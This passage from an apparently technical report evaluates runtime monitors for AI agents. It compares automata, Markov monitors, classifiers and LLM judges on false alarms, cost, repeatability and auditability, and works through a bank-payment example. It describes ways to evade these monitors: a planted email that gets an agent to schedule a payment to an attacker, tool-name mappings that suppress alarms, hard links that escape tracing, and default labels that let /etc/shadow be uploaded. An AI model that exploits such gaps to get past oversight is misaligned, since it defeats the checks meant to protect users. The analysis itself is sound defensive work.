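Mined rules and Markov chains may need new traces whenever the agent's language model changes. The payee rule doesn't depend on the model, but someone has to update its mapping whenever the bank adds a way to transfer money.

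A small change to the surrounding program can make a monitor much less useful. Many of the errors that Gurram's monitor detected occurred because the agent's instructions didn't list the tools' parameters. Once the instructions included them, most malformed calls disappeared, and the rule about tool errors stopped the agent in only 2.7% of traces.

An LLM judge takes the least work to set up because an operator can start with a written description of what to block. The operator still needs labeled runs to measure how often the judge is wrong, and has to repeat the measurement when the provider replaces the model.

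### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a share π of all runs are attacks, and a monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm comes from an attack is

P(attack | alarm) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses this formula to argue that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Its example is a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions of ten records each, so on average 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) reproduces this example for a university course.

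If the detector flags every intrusive record and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, 66% of its alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms well before the share fell that low, and thought most would lose all faith in a detector if half its alarms were false.

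The table applies the same calculation to three agent monitors, using the rates from the earlier experiments. It assumes 10,000 runs, of which either 1 or 100 are attacks.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | False alarms, 1 attack | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms, 100 attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Mode with policy | 3.5% | 350 | 0.25% | 347 | 20% |
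| Tether | 4.7% | 470 | 0.21% | 465 | 18% |
| Five general rules | 29.3% | 2,930 | 0.02% | 2,901 | 2.4% |

With one attack in 10,000 runs, a reviewer of Tether's alarms would look at about 470 harmless runs to find it. With one attack in 100, there would be fewer than five false alarms for each real one. Over the same number of runs, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all runs are harmless in both cases. Tether's developers cite Axelsson and expect most blocks in real use to be false alarms.

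If one run in 10,000 is an attack, even a monitor that catches every attack would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. Tether's rate is 470 times as high. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.01%, a monitor would have to complete about 30,000 independent harmless runs without a false alarm. Tether's test had 1,590 harmless runs, so even a perfect result would only have shown a rate below about 0.19%.

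According to Beznosov's slides, detectors that look for specified forbidden patterns usually have a very low false-positive rate. The five general rules are an exception because they forbid kinds of action that honest users also request.

These projections assume that an operator's harmless runs resemble those in the tests. In 10,000 runs, Auto Mode with the policy would raise about 1,470 false alarms at its rate in system administration, but only 170 at its rate in software work. Tether would raise fewer than Auto Mode in system administration (230) but more in software work (500).

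False alarms also tend to repeat. If a nightly job triggers an alarm every time it runs, a reviewer can deal with it once and add an exception. Unrequested changes to system files caused 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms. Permitting those changes would lower its false alarm rate to 1.5%, but would also let attackers make them.

A safer way to reduce false alarms is to monitor only the runs in which an attack could happen. Suppose every attack arrives by outside email, and only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs read any. If the false-positive rate is the same in those runs, monitoring only them would cut Tether's false alarms from 470 to 47 without missing the attack. This depends on knowing every route an attack can take. It wouldn't help against an attacker who has stolen a user's account and doesn't need email.

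### When lower recall is the better choice

The operator has to weigh the cost of missing an attack, M, against the cost of reviewing an alarm, R. If a review always stops a real attack in time, the expected cost per run is

π(1 − r)M + (πr + (1 − π)f)R

The first term is for missed attacks and the second for reviews. Suppose a missed attack costs $5,000 and a review $10. Leaving out the cost of running the monitors, 10,000 runs would cost:

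| Monitor | 1 attack | 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Auto Mode with policy | $4,050 | $58,400 |
| Tether | $4,710 | $5,650 |
| Five general rules | $30,800 | $179,200 |

With one attack, Auto Mode is cheaper than Tether although it misses 10.8% of attacks. The missed attacks cost $540 on average, but the operator saves $1,200 on reviews. The five general rules cost six times as much as having no monitor. With 100 attacks, Tether is by far the cheapest, and even the five rules are much better than having no monitor.

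The choice between two monitors changes when a missed attack costs

M = R × (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (difference in f)/(difference in r))

The differences for these two monitors are 1.2 and 10.8 percentage points. At one attack in 10,000, Tether is the better choice if a missed attack costs more than about $11,100. At one in 100, the threshold is $120.

Running costs can reverse a close result. In the gating experiment, the judge that read every action used 47,800 tokens per run. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 10,000 runs would cost about $1,430, more than Auto Mode's $660 advantage in the first column. The tuned gate used 14,600 tokens per run, which would cost about $440 for the same number of runs. But a gate could lower recall, and Tether's running cost is unknown.

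Recall also has to be measured on the attacks the operator expects. Tether's 100% recall applies only to attacks whose actions it can trace and model. If many attacks consist of harmful code written to a permitted file, Tether could have lower recall than the judge as well as more false alarms, which would make it the worse choice at any value of M.

The assumption that reviewers recognise every attack is optimistic. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they had no alarm to warn them, so reviewers might do better. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of attacks, a missed attack would have to cost about $34,600 for Tether to be worth having, compared with $4,710 if they recognised every attack. Blocking automatically avoids that problem, but then R is the cost of the user's interrupted work, which may be well above $10.

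*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks: acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies that use waiting times to decide when to respond. A simple policy of this kind would be to wait for a second alarm. Suppose one user in 100 is an attacker who attacks on every run, and a monitor has Tether's detection and false-alarm rates. After one alarm, there is an 18% chance that the user is an attacker. After alarms on two runs in a row, the chance is 82% if false alarms are independent.

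False alarms often won't be independent, since an honest user who repeats an unusual task can set off the same one twice. Waiting for a second alarm also lets the first attack succeed. That may be acceptable when someone is probing a system, but not when the attack is a large bank transfer.

If a monitor estimates the probability of an attack, a review is worthwhile when that probability exceeds R/M, which is 10/5,000 = 0.2% in this example. This works only if the estimate reflects how common attacks are in actual use. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless runs gives a transfer a 75% chance of being an attack. Such a transfer is then three times as common among attacks as among harmless runs. If only one run in 10,000 is an attack, the odds are 3 × 1/9,999, or a chance of about 0.03%, so the review isn't worth $10.

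## What can be checked after an alarm

Suppose a bank's monitor blocks an agent's $900 transfer to an account number from an emailed invoice. The customer complains that the money was for a plumber she paid last spring through a scheduled payment. The agent had looked up her scheduled payments before the transfer, and the plumber's account was in the result. The bank now has to find out why the monitor blocked the transfer and decide whether to change the monitor.

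How well the bank can check an alarm afterward depends on four things: whether someone else can get the same verdict from the same trace, whether the bank can state the reason for the verdict, whether anyone could have checked the decision rule before the bank used it, and whether the bank can find an error and fix it without causing others. These properties are separate from the ability to catch attacks. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm gives reproducible verdicts but misses every attack.

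### Repeating the verdict

An automaton's verdict is determined by the saved events and the rule, so replaying the events later will give the same result. In the plumber example, the account starts in the state Unseen. No event that the monitor recognises as a lookup returns the account, so the transfer moves it to Violated.

Kekatos and colleagues provide the best evidence that this works in practice. They checked MonPoly's 347 alarms on the STAC attack chains with three other programs, and all three raised the same 347. One was the researchers' own reference implementation. Another was VeriMon, a version of MonPoly's core whose monitoring algorithm has a correctness proof checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The third was DejaVu, which other developers built around a different decision procedure, so it is less likely to have the same bugs as MonPoly.

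The researchers also altered synthetic traces in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, for example by adding an irrelevant event or moving an approval outside its time limit. MonPoly gave the expected verdict in all 780 cases. Because the researchers wrote these traces to fit the policies, the perfect score is evidence about the software, not about recall on real attacks.

A Markov monitor's verdict is just as easy to repeat, because it is arithmetic on stored numbers. In the earlier banking example, the estimate of 0.75 will exceed the threshold of 0.6 every time. A trained classifier with fixed weights also gives the same score for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, which matter only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

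An LLM judge is less predictable. Its output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. *AURA-Eval* (2026) ran three judges at temperature 0, three times each, on 84 agent traces. The first judge gave the same safety verdict in all three runs on 83 traces (98.8%), the second on 79 (94.0%) and the third on 82 (97.6%).

Those averages probably overstate how repeatable a verdict on a disputed payment would be, because the variation is concentrated in close cases. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, two runs disagreed about 32% of the time. Customers are more likely to contest close calls than obvious ones, so a bank may have the most trouble reproducing the verdicts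 it most needs to reproduce. At temperature 1.0, two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of their verdicts on average.

A language model judge can give the same verdict repeatedly and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Individual runs of the small model Qwen 3 8B matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as consistent between runs (98.6%), but the swap changed only 2.2% of its verdicts.

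The provider may also withdraw the judge model. The bank can then no longer repeat the verdict, but it can keep a good record of it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) publishes 400 labeled agent traces, all 2,000 raw verdicts and a hash of every judge prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Outsiders can use these files to recalculate the published results and confirm which prompts the judges received.

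| Monitor | What the bank needs to repeat the verdict | What it also needs to check the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | raw trace, event mapping, rule | the policy that the rule should express |
| Markov monitor | raw trace, predicates, probabilities, threshold | training runs and their labels |
| Trained classifier | raw trace, input code, weights, threshold | training data, labeled test traces |
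| LLM judge | full prompt, model version, settings (and the result may still differ) | labeled test traces, each judged several times |

### Giving the reason

The automaton blocked the transfer because the agent called it for an account that wasn't in the set of known payees. This is the complete reason, since the monitor used no other information, and it gives the customer a specific fact to dispute.

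The Markov monitor raised the alarm because 30 of 40 earlier runs in the same state were labeled attacks. The bank can report this figure exactly, but it describes other people's payments. The figure depends on the predicates that define the state, which here don't include whether the payee had received a scheduled payment. It also depends on who labeled the 40 runs. If seven of the 30 were honest payments labeled as attacks by mistake, the estimate would be 23/40 = 0.575, and the monitor would have allowed the transfer.

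The bank can't tell from a score of 0.93 why a classifier raised an alarm, but it can change parts of the trace and see whether the score changes. If replacing the customer's name lowers the score to 0.4, the classifier has probably learned something irrelevant. The identity clue in DriftNet's training data shows that this is a realistic worry. However, the bank will find only the influences it thinks to test.

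An LLM judge can give its reason in plain English, for example that the user never mentioned this payee. That statement may be true even if something else decided the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching irrelevant labels to pairs of texts, such as the date 1950 on one answer and 2025 on the other. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged, and checked both the verdict and the judge's explanation.

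On answers to factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, and none of its explanations cited the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged stories, the change was 71 points, and none of its explanations cited the dates either. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B cited the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations of factual answers, although the dates still influenced them. On stories, those shares fell to 0% and 5%.

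These were older models, and none of them judged agent traces. Leaving out a factor also doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the researchers planted. It also points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it, so counting mentions can err in either direction.

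The bank should therefore treat the judge's explanation as a hypothesis. It can add a message in which the customer asks the agent to pay the plumber, then run the judge several times with and without that message. If the judge still blocks the transfer when the message is included, the missing mention of the plumber wasn't the only reason for the block.

### Checking the rule before use

A person can check the three-state payee automaton by hand. The meaning of its formula doesn't depend on any one program, so Kekatos and colleagues could express their STAC rule in DejaVu's logic without weakening it and get an independent check. A precise meaning also lets people prove what a policy prevents.

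Such proofs are useful for a policy as large as Tether's, whose 24 rules can interact. *Tether* proves seven properties of this policy for every finite sequence of allowed actions. One is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. Another is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context contains none at the start.

The proof of the second property goes one action at a time. The context's label is Sensitive or lower at the start. Suppose it is still Sensitive or lower after some number of actions, and consider the next one. Of the eleven kinds of action, nine don't change the context's label. The other two are reading a resource and receiving data from the network. If T is the context's confidentiality label and σ(r) is the label of the new data, either action changes the context's label to

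T′ = the higher of T and σ(r)

The policy allows these two actions only if σ(r) is Sensitive or lower. T is also Sensitive or lower, so T′ must be too. No single allowed action can raise the label to Secret, so no sequence of them can either.

The full theorem covers the data as well as the labels, so the proof must also rule out laundering. If the agent could copy a Secret file to a new file labeled Public, it could read the copy without breaking the rule. Tether prevents this because its labels follow the data.

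The developers had a language model write the proofs. The proof assistant Lean reduces the risk of error by checking every step and rejecting invalid ones. If the model can't prove a property, it searches for a sequence of actions that violates it. If it finds none in the time allowed, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

Tether's perfect recall on 344 recorded attacks is evidence about those attacks and similar ones. The proof also covers sequences of abstract actions that nobody has tried, which is the strongest argument for formal monitors on auditability.

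The same technique works on part of a Markov monitor. A program can check whether any path leads to a payment to an unknown account without passing through a state in the monitor's fixed table of alarm states. A proof about the table can't show that 0.75 is the right estimate for next year's customers. The bank can't list every possible input to a classifier that reads free text, so in practice it has to rely on test traces.

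A judge's policy is the easiest to read, but the text doesn't determine how the model will apply it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning. One kind of rewrite moved an exception from the middle of the text to a separate section at the front. Three annotators had to confirm that each version was equivalent. Four small commercial models then judged agent traces under the versions at temperature 0.

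The equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71%, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the models were clearly using the policy. By these figures, the change in leniency had a much larger effect than the equivalent rewrites, although Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength.

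The study also deliberately used many ambiguous traces. Half of those from one benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the benchmark as a whole, so verdicts may change less often in ordinary use. Even so, between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes under the equivalent rewrites. A bank that uses a smaller judge should test it again after every edit to the policy, including edits that only tidy the wording.

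### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a rule applies to the events the rule receives, which a program must first produce from the raw trace. The four programs that agreed on the STAC alarms all used the same mapping from trace to events, so a mistake in that mapping would have given them the same wrong answer.

Kekatos and colleagues found two such mistakes in their AgentDojo results. Their script identified approvals by searching tool names for strings such as `ack`, short for "acknowledge". Because "slack" also contains `ack`, the script counted 595 calls to `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. The script also counted a lookup of authorised personnel as an approval. Correcting these errors raised recall from 40.3% to 63.9% in the Slack suite and from 61.6% to 70.2% overall.

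The other mistake was counting read-only transaction lookups as payments. Correcting it lowered overall recall slightly, to 70.1%, and cut the false-positive rate from 32.5% to 29.3%. The temporal formula stayed the same throughout.

The corrected list could still wrongly suppress alarms when an agent uses other tools. It includes `grant` as a word for approval, so a call to a tool named `grant_access` would suppress all later alarms in that run, even though granting access may itself be the attack.

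To measure how much the mapping matters, the researchers labeled 54 tool names by hand. The script agreed with them on 47. They then replayed the runs with four mappings, two of which gave identical results:

| Mapping | AgentDojo recall | AgentDojo false-positive rate | STAC recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, as corrected | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels where available, or keywords plus hand labels | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
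| Ignoring tools that match several kinds of action | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

The hand labels made the mapping more accurate, but they also made the false-positive rate much worse, because the rule forbids too much and the new labels marked more of the tools that honest users need as risky.

Tether's proofs have the same limit. Early versions failed to trace hard links, which give one file a second name. If the agent reaches a Secret file through a name the monitor doesn't connect to that file, the secret may leak even though the theorem about abstract actions is still true.

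A proof also cannot establish that the policy is the right one. Two of Tether's seven properties concern lists of blocked and permitted hosts. In the printed default policy, the blocked list is empty and the permitted list has a wildcard that matches every host. Both theorems hold, but they exclude no hosts until the operator fills in the lists for a task.

The default labels also need review. They classify `/etc/shadow`, the Linux file that holds password hashes, as Internal, and the policy lets the agent send Internal data to any permitted host. Unless another setting gives the file a stricter label, the agent could upload it to such a host without violating any of the seven properties.

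A language model could help write the rules, but someone would have to check their meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the correct meaning. A program can easily confirm that a formula is grammatical, but a grammatical formula can still be wrong, like the rule Claude wrote for a shop's customer records.

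### Finding and repairing the error

In the plumber's case, replaying the automaton shows that the account never entered the set of known payees, although a lookup had returned it. The mapping includes `get_transactions` but not `get_scheduled_transactions`. Adding the missing name takes one line, and the bank can then replay its saved traces to see which other verdicts change.

The repair may also allow a new attack. A planted email could have the agent schedule a payment to the attacker, look up the scheduled payments, and then send money to an account that now counts as known. The monitor stops this only if the mapping treats scheduling a payment as a transfer, so that the payee rule blocks the first step. Testing against old traces won't reveal the problem unless one of them contains this attack. A search for counterexamples like Tether's could find the three-step sequence before the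 bank deploys the change, if its model of the bank includes scheduled payments.

To correct the Markov monitor, the bank makes the same change to the mapping and recounts the runs. Suppose eight of the 40 earlier runs also involved payees with past scheduled payments, and none of the eight involved an attack. The estimated attack rate then rises to 30/32, or 94%, for the remaining runs and falls to zero for payments like the plumber's. But eight runs without an attack are still compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 31%, so the bank would need more data before relying on the estimate of zero.

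The bank could retrain a classifier with the plumber's payment labeled harmless. Retraining can change the weights used for every trace, including traces unrelated to scheduled payments. The bank can find some unwanted changes by replaying saved traces, but there is no single line it can inspect to see what changed.

The bank could add a sentence to a judge's prompt saying that payees in past scheduled payments count as known. This won't help if the judge, like Anthropic's Auto Mode, doesn't receive tool results, because the list of those payments is in the results. If the judge does receive them, the bank still has to separate the effect of the new sentence from ordinary variation between runs. The least consistent judge in *AURA-Eval* gave inconsistent verdicts on five of 84 traces over three runs. Two runs of that judge with the same prompt would differ on about three traces, so three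 changed verdicts after an edit would not be evidence that the edit had any effect.
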